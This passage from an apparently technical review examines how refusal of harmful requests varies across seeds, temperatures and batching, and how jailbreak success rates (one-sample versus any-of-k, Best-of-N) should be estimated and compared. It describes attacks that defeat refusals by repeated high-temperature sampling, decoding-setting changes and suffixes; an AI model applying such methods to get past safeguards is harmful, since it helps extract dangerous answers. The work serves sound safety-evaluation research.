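The lower settings can remove variation altogether, because top-p sampling discards the less likely of two tokens once the other's probability exceeds 95%. If the first token after the CoT determines whether the model refuses or answers, this happens at a temperature of 0.6 whenever the likelier token has a probability above about 85% at a temperature of 1. A model that departs from its usual answer in up to about 15% of samples at its default settings would then look perfectly consistent. These settings could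 explain some of the near-zero variation within GPT-OSS-20B's CoTs, and repeating the nested design at the model's defaults would show how much.

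## Repeating a request across seeds and temperatures

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled every model at one temperature, so their data can't show how refusal changes with temperature. Larsen varied both the temperature and the random seed in a study first published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. The study is a large test of whether a model treats a repeated request consistently, but at least three of its four models answer without reasoning first.

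### Twenty outputs for every prompt

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request at four temperatures, with five seeds at each, giving 20 outputs per request for each model and 70,080 in total. Larsen left top-p sampling off. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge for the main comparison and labelled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

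A prompt flips if its outputs don't all get the same label. Over all 20 outputs, 18.4% of prompts flipped for Gemma 3 12B and between 26% and 28% for the other three models. The table gives the flip rate among the five outputs at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 14% |
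| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

The compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, so more flipping did not mean more compliance. Larsen thinks the low rate may reflect less coherent outputs.

Many flips also don't involve full compliance. If partial answers count as compliance, the average flip rate over 20 outputs falls from 24.9% to 17.8%, and if they count as refusals it falls to 11.4%. Qwen3-8B, for example, complied fully in only about 1% of its outputs (roughly 175 of 17,520), yet about 243 of its prompts flipped. Even if those 175 outputs all came from different prompts, dozens of prompts must have flipped only between refusal and a partial answer.

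Measured stability also depends on the mix of requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 outputs shared a label, compared with 22% of the hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A test set without requests for song lyrics or book passages would probably make the same models look much steadier.

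### The flip rate depends on the number of samples

Suppose a model complies with a prompt with probability p and otherwise refuses. In n independent outputs, the chance of seeing both labels is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

| Compliance probability | Flips in 5 outputs | Flips in 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |

The model behaves identically in both columns, but its flip rate can more than triple when the researcher draws more samples. With enough outputs, every prompt flips unless its compliance probability is exactly 0% or 100%. Flip rates can therefore be compared only if they use the same number of outputs per prompt, and Larsen's headline range of 18% to 28% can't be compared with the figures for a single temperature.

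The headline range also mixes four temperatures in equal parts, so it doesn't measure the variation a user would see at any one temperature.

A flip rate also treats a prompt with one compliant output in 20 the same as a prompt with ten. A better summary is the chance that two different outputs, picked at random from the sample, disagree. If c of n outputs comply, this is

2c(n − c) / (n(n − 1))

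The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of output pairs in which one output refuses and the other complies. It is 10% when one of 20 outputs complies and 53% when ten do. Its average value doesn't depend on the number of outputs sampled, so researchers can compare results from studies with different sample sizes.

### The Safety Stability Index and the majority label

Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index (SSI), the share of a prompt's outputs that carry its most common label:

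SSI = (count of the most common label) / N

The agreement score runs from about 1/3, when the three labels are equally common, to 1, when all outputs agree. The average over prompts and models fell from 0.977 at a temperature of zero to 0.942 at 1.0. The change is small because most prompts get the same label every time at any temperature.

Despite its name, the index measures only consistency. A model that complied with every harmful request every time would score a perfect 1. A request sampled twenty times scores 0.75 whether the model refuses fifteen times and complies five times or the reverse.

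The SSI also depends on the number of samples. It tends to fall as samples are added, while the flip rate rises, so using few samples makes a model look more stable than it is. For a prompt with a 50% probability of compliance, the index should be 0.5, but one label will usually be ahead by chance, so the average index is 0.69 with five outputs and 0.59 with 20.

Larsen measured how often a single output's label matched the most common label among the five outputs at the same temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. With three outputs, agreement was 99.7% and 94.8%. Larsen concludes that one output is enough under greedy decoding, but that higher temperatures require more.

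The experiment checks each output against a majority label that was computed partly from that same output, which inflates agreement. For a prompt with a compliance probability of 50%, one output agrees with the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a separate group. The single-output agreement rate is equal to the average SSI. If four outputs out of five refuse, the SSI is 0.8, and a randomly chosen output matches the majority 80% of the time. The 98.7% and 90.3% are therefore not independent evidence that one output is reliable. Using all five outputs gives 100% agreement by definition, so the experiment can't show that five are enough either. A fair test would compare small samples with a reference label from a separate, much larger set of outputs.

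Even a perfectly estimated majority label would hide risk. If 9 of 20 outputs comply and 11 refuse, the majority label is still refusal. With three labels, refusal can be the most common at only 8 of 20 outputs, alongside 6 partial and 6 compliant answers. High agreement at a temperature of zero shows that the greedy result is repeatable, but the model might still answer the same prompt a third of the time at the temperature people use.

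### Did any of the four models reason first?

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B are chat models. Qwen3-8B can run with reasoning on or off, and Larsen doesn't state which setting the study used. Reasoning was probably on, because the study used each model's default prompt format and Qwen3 reasons by default.

If so, Larsen's 512-token cap on outputs is also a problem, because it is often too short for a reasoning model to finish its CoT. The judge would then have labelled many pieces of unfinished reasoning with no answer. This could help explain why Qwen3-8B had the highest flip rate at temperature zero, little change above 0.3 and almost no full compliance, though a chat model could also produce that pattern. Either way, the study doesn't reliably estimate how stable a reasoning model's final answers are.

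### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

Larsen's flip rates at a temperature of zero should be surprising, because greedy decoding doesn't draw random numbers. Fixing the seed therefore can't make greedy outputs repeatable, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that this common precaution isn't always enough.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

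Rounding makes results vary between runs only if the order of addition changes. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the software may choose a different order for a different batch size. Hydari and Iqbal, following work at Thinking Machines Lab, explain that a request can get slightly different logits in another batch even when the computation is repeatable for a given batch. On a public service, the batch depends on how many other people are using it. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines Lab post, which calls this varying load the primary reason that nearly all such services are nondeterministic.

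*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit matters only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. The greedy choice can then switch, and every later token depends on the new one. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt in five batch arrangements. Four outputs matched, and the fifth, from a batch of eight, diverged at token 58.

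Larsen checked how often this happened by comparing the text of the five greedy outputs. All five were identical for 73.4% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B but for only 17.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. Outputs with different text can still get the same label, but the judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 Qwen2.5 prompts whose five outputs were identical. If it were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, judge noise alone would produce about 51 flips, compared with the 81 that Larsen counted at temperature zero. Only one of the 643 Llama 3.1 8B prompts with identical outputs got mixed labels, so most of that model's flips probably come from changes in the text.

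Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found similar instability in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they repeated greedy runs, between 12% and 58% of the responses matched exactly, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. These flip rates are based on two runs, whereas Larsen's rates of 4.9% to 12.0% are based on five. If a prompt gets its less common label 1% of the time, its label will differ between two runs about 2% of the time and among five runs about 5% of the time. Multiplying the two-run rates by 2.5 gives 2.5% to 11%, close to Larsen's range.

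Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the explanation by changing the batch size under greedy decoding. Across 15 small chat models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases from an earlier test of three of these models in which a label had appeared to change. With standard software, 22 labels flipped. With software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, no labels flipped and the text never changed. Batching therefore explains the flips on that hardware and software.

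Kadadekar's hand check found that only 17 of the 63 apparent changes in the three-model test were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting these errors lowered the estimated rate of change to about 0.16%, though only one person did the checking.

Greedy decoding is still fairly repeatable when refusal is averaged over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that flips towards refusal and away from it nearly cancelled, and that the gap between refusal of harmful and harmless requests changed by only 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. Changes of that size wouldn't overturn the large differences in Yang and colleagues' steering experiments.

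Reasoning models' outputs are probably less repeatable because they are longer. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens. If 58% of 500-token outputs match exactly and the risk of diverging is the same at every token, only about 0.4% of 5,000-token outputs will match. We don't know how many verdicts would also change, since two differently worded chains of thought can lead to the same refusal.

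### A hundred samples per prompt

Two 2026 studies by Broadwater sampled each prompt more heavily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, from February and since revised, tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, from April, used the same models and sampling plan on about 225 prompts.

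Both papers begin with a calibration test on Gemma 3N E4B, in which the failure rate rose from 5.5% at zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. A failure here is any output that the judge doesn't consider safe and coherent, which includes gibberish and answers that avoid the request without clearly refusing it. The February paper separates these for two of the models at zero:

| Model | Harmful | No clear refusal | Gibberish | All failures |
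|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3N E4B | 5.4% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

Gemma 3N E4B fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if every failure counts, but 11 times as often if gibberish is excluded.

In the April paper, four models had an average failure rate of 14.4%, based on three outputs per prompt at temperature zero. Three of the models had rates between about 7% and 11%, and the fourth had a rate of 31.9%. Broadwater reports that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples, and argues that tests with few samples systematically underestimate the risk.

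That argument rests on confusing two rates. One output per prompt gives a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than 100 outputs do, but not a systematically lower one. More samples raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, which is a different rate. The two papers are still right that a few outputs can't show how often a particular prompt fails.

Another problem with the February paper's comparison of few and many samples is that something besides the number of samples must have changed, perhaps the scoring. With three outputs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 on a scale that gives 1 for a safe output, 0.5 for no clear refusal and 0 for other failures. Applying that scale to the labels from 100 outputs gives 0.805 + 0.5 × 0.141, or about 0.88. The prompts and temperature were the same, so the two scores should agree within sampling error, but they differ by about six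 standard errors.

The two papers also report different effects of temperature. In the April paper, failures became more common as temperature rose. In the February paper, failure rates for three of the models barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%. The February comparison is fairer because Broadwater used the same prompts and equal numbers of outputs at each temperature.

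### Temperature sweeps on reasoning models

A temperature sweep can easily mislead. GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model in Broadwater's studies, had a lower total failure rate at higher temperatures, but most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish. DeepSeek-AI had found that greedy decoding makes long outputs repeat themselves, so a higher temperature may only have restored readable text. Only about 1.7% of outputs at temperature zero were harmful or lacked a clear refusal. The paper doesn't break down the failures at higher temperatures, so that share could have risen, for example to 3% at a temperature of 0.8, while the total failure rate fell.

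*SafeChain* varied temperature and top-p on two distilled models, Distill-Qwen-7B and Distill-Llama-8B, and measured the share of prompts for which all five sampled outputs were safe. For Distill-Qwen-7B, this share fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p had little effect.

The all-five measure would tend to fall even if the average output stayed equally safe. At a very low temperature, the five outputs are nearly copies, so they are usually all safe or all unsafe. As they become more varied, the chance that at least one is unsafe goes up. Results from the same study at a single sampled setting show how far apart the two measures can be:

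| Model | Safe outputs, greedy | Safe outputs, sampled | Prompts with five safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 18.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% | 58.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 93.7% | 78.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 97.1% | 97.0% | 93.3% |

Average safety was higher with sampling than with greedy decoding for seven of the 12 models in this comparison and lower for five, so greedy decoding had no consistent effect. The greedy runs used 310 StrongREJECT requests while the sampled runs used a subset of 60, which could account for some of the larger gaps. The researchers also judged the reasoning and the answer together, so an unsafe CoT can count against a model that goes on to refuse.

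*Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested attacks on safety guardrails that rely on reasoning, at temperatures from 0 to 1.6, and found that their success changed only marginally. An attack that nearly always works leaves little room for temperature to make a difference, so this result doesn't show that ordinary refusals are equally insensitive to temperature.

Very few studies have swept temperature on reasoning models, and these three don't report how each prompt's probability of compliance changes with temperature. They can't show whether a steering result measured with greedy decoding would hold at the settings people use.

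### What a sound sweep would measure

The basic result should be a curve for each prompt showing its compliance probability at each temperature, because an average over prompts can stay flat while every prompt's probability changes. Suppose the first token is either one that leads to refusal or one that leads to compliance, and the refusal token's logit is 2 higher than the compliance token's for one prompt and 2 lower for another. Raising the temperature moves both compliance probabilities toward 50%, but their average is 50% at every temperature.

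| Temperature | Compliance, first prompt | Compliance, second prompt | Average | Chance that each prompt flips in 5 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.4% | 96.6% | 50% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 50% | 47% |

The average alone would show no effect of temperature, and the flips alone would show a large loss of stability, but neither would show that requests the model normally refuses had become riskier. A reasoning model samples many tokens before it answers, so its curves may not follow this simple shape and are worth measuring.

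*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) offers a useful starting point. It sorts prompts by their greedy label, samples each one with ten seeds at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and measures how many greedy refusals survive, without counting degenerate text as refusal. A sweep should also track the prompts the model answered, because following only the refused ones would miss changes from answering to refusing. For a reasoning model, each sample needs a newly generated CoT and enough tokens to finish, and the paper's limit of 128 new tokens would cut off most CoTs. Gibberish and unfinished outputs should be counted separately.

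The sweep should include the temperature and top-p recommended by each model's developer, because those are closest to how people run the model. These settings differ between models. *SafeChain* lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the DeepSeek distillations, but 0.7 and 0.8 for QwQ-32B-Preview. Running all the models at a shared set of temperatures, with top-p held fixed, shows how each responds to temperature. The sweep should also include greedy decoding as a separate condition, either repeated at several batch sizes or run with software that removes batch effects.

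Seeds should be nested within temperatures, which means treating the outputs at each temperature as a fresh set of draws. Seed 42 at 0.3 and seed 42 at 1.0 aren't a matched pair, any more than the same seed in two models would be. But the prompts are the same at every temperature, so the error on a difference between temperatures should be estimated by resampling whole prompts, each with all its outputs, as Broadwater's February comparison does.

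Five outputs per temperature are too few to plot a curve for each prompt. If none of the five complies, the 95% Wilson interval for that prompt's compliance rate still extends to 43%, and with 20 outputs it extends to 16%. A sweep of 100 requests at five settings with 20 outputs each needs 10,000 outputs. Repeating it for Yang and colleagues' six steering conditions would take 60,000. That is fewer than Larsen generated, although a reasoning model's outputs would be much longer.

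## Which rate to estimate and how many samples it takes

Sampling many responses to a prompt gives an estimate of its compliance probability. Most studies publish only a single attack success rate (ASR), and the same probabilities can produce very different ASRs depending on how the researchers combine them.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two ASRs supports a conclusion about safety only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly. They use the analogy of a medical trial, where finding that more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one would not show that the new treatment was better.

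### Rates that count different things

Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one. The established attack searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and Huang and colleagues drew one output per request using the final string. Their own attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. They drew 392 outputs per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising output, and the attack counted as a success if the judge accepted that output.

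If a model answers a request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 392 outputs is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% and the 31% therefore don't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts too, using the strings it generates during its search.

Even when two rates count the same thing, they may not be valid measures of safety. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. The researchers also warn against comparing ASRs between risk categories, because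 nobody has checked that requests in different categories are equally hard to get answered.

### Three rates from the same probabilities

Let pᵢ be the compliance probability of prompt i. Three summaries are common:

- **One-sample rate:** the mean of pᵢ over all prompts.
- **Any-of-k rate:** the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which is the expected share of prompts with at least one compliant output in k independent attempts.
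- **Share that never complies:** the share of prompts with pᵢ = 0.

Suppose model A always complies on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B complies 10% of the time on every prompt. Model C complies 20% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half.

| Model | One sample | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | Never complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | 0% |
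| C | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

As k grows, the any-of-k rate approaches 100% minus the share of prompts with which the model never complies. Only model A reaches that limit with one attempt.

No experiment can measure the share of prompts that never get a compliant output, because the next sample might always be the first to comply. Without top-p or a similar cutoff, every token has some chance of being sampled, so pᵢ is never exactly zero. The share of prompts with pᵢ above a stated threshold, such as 1%, is a more practical measure.

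Chouldechova and colleagues found real cases where the one-sample and any-of-k rates diverge. They repeated the experiment by Huang and colleagues on 100 requests, but drew 49 outputs per request at every setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-sample rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature because the compliance probabilities of individual requests spread out. Many fell, but more rose from almost zero to a small positive value.

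Suppose a higher temperature lowers one request's compliance probability from 90% to 60% and raises ten others from zero to 3%, which leaves the average one-sample rate unchanged. With 49 attempts at each request, the first is still almost certain to succeed at least once, and each of the other ten now has a 78% chance of doing so. In Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the one-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature. Both are chat models, so the experiment doesn't show which pattern reasoning models follow.

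### Typical use and persistent users

The one-sample rate suits questions about ordinary use. If 1,000 people each send one request drawn from the test distribution and the rate is 10%, about 100 will get a harmful answer, whether the model resembles A or B. The rate also doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of k, so results are easier to compare across studies.

The any-of-k rate suits questions about someone who keeps trying. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, argue that it is the more realistic measure of risk, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. They also show that it can rank attacks differently from the one-attempt rate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters in the request had a lower one-attempt success rate than one that adds a suffix written by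 a trained model. The letter-altering attack was ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffix attack.

Repeated sampling is a strong attack by this measure. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful response. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about the same number of attempts, reported 88% for the best one on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and the set includes the harmless requests described above, so the 83% isn't a measure of how often the model does harm. Still, the result suggests that a new jailbreak with a high any-of-k rate may add little to repeating the original request.

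The right k depends on what limits the user. A company can slow down or ban an account that sends the same harmful request repeatedly, but nobody can do this for a model that runs on the user's own computer. The user must also be able to tell which output is the useful one. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by using a separate scoring model to choose one output per request for the judge to grade, and the success rate fell only modestly. But their scorer had similar training to the judge, so a person who doesn't know the subject might choose less well.

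Anyone who can steer a model's activations has its weights and can sample from it as often as they like, so the any-of-k rate is a reasonable measure of the harm steering makes possible. But the rate saturates, so it can hide differences in how well steering works in two models. If steering raises the one-sample compliance rate from 5% to 60% on every prompt, the any-of-100 rate only rises from 99.4% to 100%. To compare the effect of an intervention, researchers need the one-sample rate or the individual probabilities. Publishing the number of compliant outputs for each prompt would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

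### Estimating the any-of-k rate

The obvious way to estimate a prompt's any-of-k rate is to take the observed share of compliant outputs, p̂, and compute 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses the same rate to measure success at programming, shows that this consistently gives too low an answer. If c of n outputs comply, an unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

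where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. The fraction is the chance that k outputs picked from the n, without picking any twice, are all refusals.

If each output has a 10% chance of complying with a prompt, the prompt's true any-of-10 rate is 65%. With 20 outputs, the obvious method gives 57% on average and the unbiased method gives 65%. The unbiased estimate is still noisy for a single prompt. It is 0% if none of the 20 outputs complies, 50% if one does and 76% if two do. It therefore works best as an average over many prompts.

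The formula needs at least k outputs per prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that they must be independent draws from the model for the same prompt, and that n should be reasonably large relative to k. For the draws to be independent, a reasoning model must write a new CoT for every output. Suppose that 40% of a model's CoTs on some prompt always lead to compliance and the rest always lead to refusal. Five attempts with new CoTs succeed at least once 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). Five answers generated from the same CoT succeed at least once only 40% of the time, because they all comply or all refuse. Reusing CoTs would make the model look much safer against a persistent user than it is.

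### What a run of refusals rules out

If none of a prompt's n outputs complies, the estimated compliance probability is zero, but the true probability could be well above that. The standard 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n refusals in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs, all refusals | 95% upper bound on compliance probability |
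|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. It is the one-sided form of the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval.

These bounds matter for the 24 prompts that all four reasoning models in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study "always" refused. Each model gave up to 25 outputs per prompt, which would rule out compliance probabilities above 11% if the outputs were independent. But the outputs came from only five CoTs per prompt, and if the CoT determines whether the model complies, the bound rises to 45%. Even at 11%, a user who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

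The bound also assumes that the researcher picked the prompt before seeing the results. Out of 100 prompts with a 5% compliance probability, about 28 would show no compliance in 25 independent outputs. A researcher who selects the prompts that showed no compliance will include these 28, and should draw new samples to estimate how often the model complies with the selected prompts.

### More prompts or more samples?

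To estimate the one-sample rate, researchers can test more prompts or sample each prompt more often. With n prompts and m independent outputs per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is

between/n + within/(nm)

Here "between" is the variance of pᵢ across prompts, and "within" is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance among outputs to the same prompt. More prompts shrink both terms, but more samples per prompt shrink only the second. If some outputs share a CoT, the design effect reduces the benefit of a larger m.

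Models A and B show the two extremes. With 100 prompts and one output each, both rates have a standard error of 3 points. Sampling ten outputs per prompt reduces it to 0.9 points for model B, where all the variance is within prompts, but doesn't reduce it for model A, which gives the same result every time for a given prompt.

Miller uses an example between these extremes, in which pᵢ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The variance is then 1/12 between prompts and 1/6 within them. The table uses these values to show four ways of dividing up 1,000 outputs.

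| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 points |

For a fixed number of outputs, using more prompts always estimates the average rate at least as precisely as taking more outputs per prompt. But one output per prompt can't separate variance between prompts from variance between outputs for the same prompt, so 500 prompts with two outputs each may be a better design, with only a small loss of precision. Estimating an any-of-10 rate without extrapolating takes at least ten outputs per prompt.

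Good harmful prompts are scarce, and many studies use a standard set of 100. Researchers can then improve precision only by sampling more outputs per prompt. With Miller's values, going from one output per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. This limit comes from the between-prompt term, which has to be included in a claim about harmful requests in general. If the researchers want to draw conclusions only about those 100 prompts, the term drops out and the variance keeps falling toward zero as they add samples.

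Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In the same example, where a single token determines which of two outcomes occurs, greedy decoding turns probabilities above 50% into 100% and those below 50% into zero. The variance within prompts disappears, but the variance between them triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance from one random sample per prompt, so greedy decoding is no more precise, and drawing more outputs per prompt can no longer reduce the error. Greedy decoding can also shift the average. If the probabilities range evenly from 1/3 to 1, their mean is 67%, but the greedy rate is 75%.

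### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models receive the same prompts, the researcher should compute the difference in compliance for each prompt and base the standard error on how much these differences vary. Some prompts are more likely than others to get an answer from almost any model, and taking differences removes this shared variation.

In Miller's example, the compliance probabilities of the two models have a correlation of 0.5. If researchers knew these probabilities exactly, pairing would reduce the variance of the difference by half, from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives a reduction of a third, to 1/9, but the formula gives a half.) With a limited number of samples, the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ is

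n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/m + σ²_B/m) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the difference in compliance probability between prompts, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the within-prompt variances of the two models. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ω² = 1/12 and both within-prompt variances at 1/6, detecting a 10-point difference takes:

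| Outputs per prompt, each model | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 328 |
| 5 | 118 |
| 10 | 92 |
| 25 | 76 |

Under these assumptions, a study with 100 prompts and one output per prompt can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. With ten outputs per prompt, it could detect a 10-point difference.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured variance within and between questions for very many model pairs. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, paired comparisons usually had more variance within questions than between them, so averaging several outputs per question helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest reliably detectable difference between typical pairs of models was 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging together reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

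Wang tested only whether answers were correct, and refusal may behave differently. Angell and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts got the same score on all ten responses, which suggests less variance within prompts and so less benefit from averaging several responses to each. The share of variance within prompts also depends on temperature. On one of Wang's coding tests, most of the variance was between questions at temperature 0.2 and within questions at 0.8, though the total variance was similar. Researchers could measure both kinds of variance for refusal in a pilot study with two outputs per prompt before choosing a design.

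Researchers often underestimate these errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, an interval labelled 95% would contain the true value only about 57% to 76% of the time. The remedies are mostly old methods. For example, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models on the same questions, uses only statistical routines that are decades old, and it groups repeated outputs to the same question when it computes errors.

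*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses two checks that would help test whether a jailbreak finding holds for a second model. One compares two sets of samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The other is an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be for the results to count as the same. Suppose steering raises compliance by 4 points more in one model than in another, with a standard error of 6 points. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −8 to +16 points, so the experiment has not shown that the two models respond alike to within 10 points.

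### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company may want to know how well a model would resist 1,000 attempts per request when it can run only 100. It can't use the unbiased estimator, which needs at least k outputs, here 1,000. A common alternative is to fit a curve to the any-of-k rate for small k and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give badly wrong predictions because the points on the curve all come from the same outputs, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The fitted curve often predicted success rates above 100%.

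Both Kazdan and colleagues and Feng and colleagues instead model how pᵢ varies between prompts. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, and fit it to the number of successes on each prompt. The values of pᵢ near zero matter most, because these prompts are the ones that have yet to fail. In the version that Feng and colleagues found most accurate, the any-of-k rate after K attempts is approximately

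1 − (1 − R) × (k/K)^α

where R is the measured any-of-k rate and α is the beta parameter that describes the values near zero. If 60% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the any-of-k formula gave an average error of 12.0 points and never overestimated the rate. That method treats any request with no success in the first 100 attempts as permanently safe.

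The targets in this test, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are chat models, so the results may not hold for reasoning models. The forecast could also be too high for reasoning models. A beta distribution assumes that every prompt has some chance of success, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. But top-p sampling can cut off a complying token completely, and if that happens at every point where the model could switch to compliance, the prompt will never succeed.

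Kazdan and colleagues also suggest drawing more samples for prompts that have rarely succeeded. Their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most samples to prompts with a compliance probability of 1/(2k), which is 5% for an any-of-10 rate and 0.5% for an any-of-100 rate. On simulated data, their adaptive method did much better than equal sampling when a few hard prompts were mixed with many easy ones, but they couldn't isolate its benefit on real data. Researchers who sample unevenly can't pool all the outputs into one rate, because the hardest prompts would count too much.

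Some failures are rare because few prompts trigger them, so more attempts at the same prompts won't find them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest compliance probability among many prompts from a small sample of them. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest probability. Suppose p is typically 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two thirds. Applying that factor for each further tenfold increase gives 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

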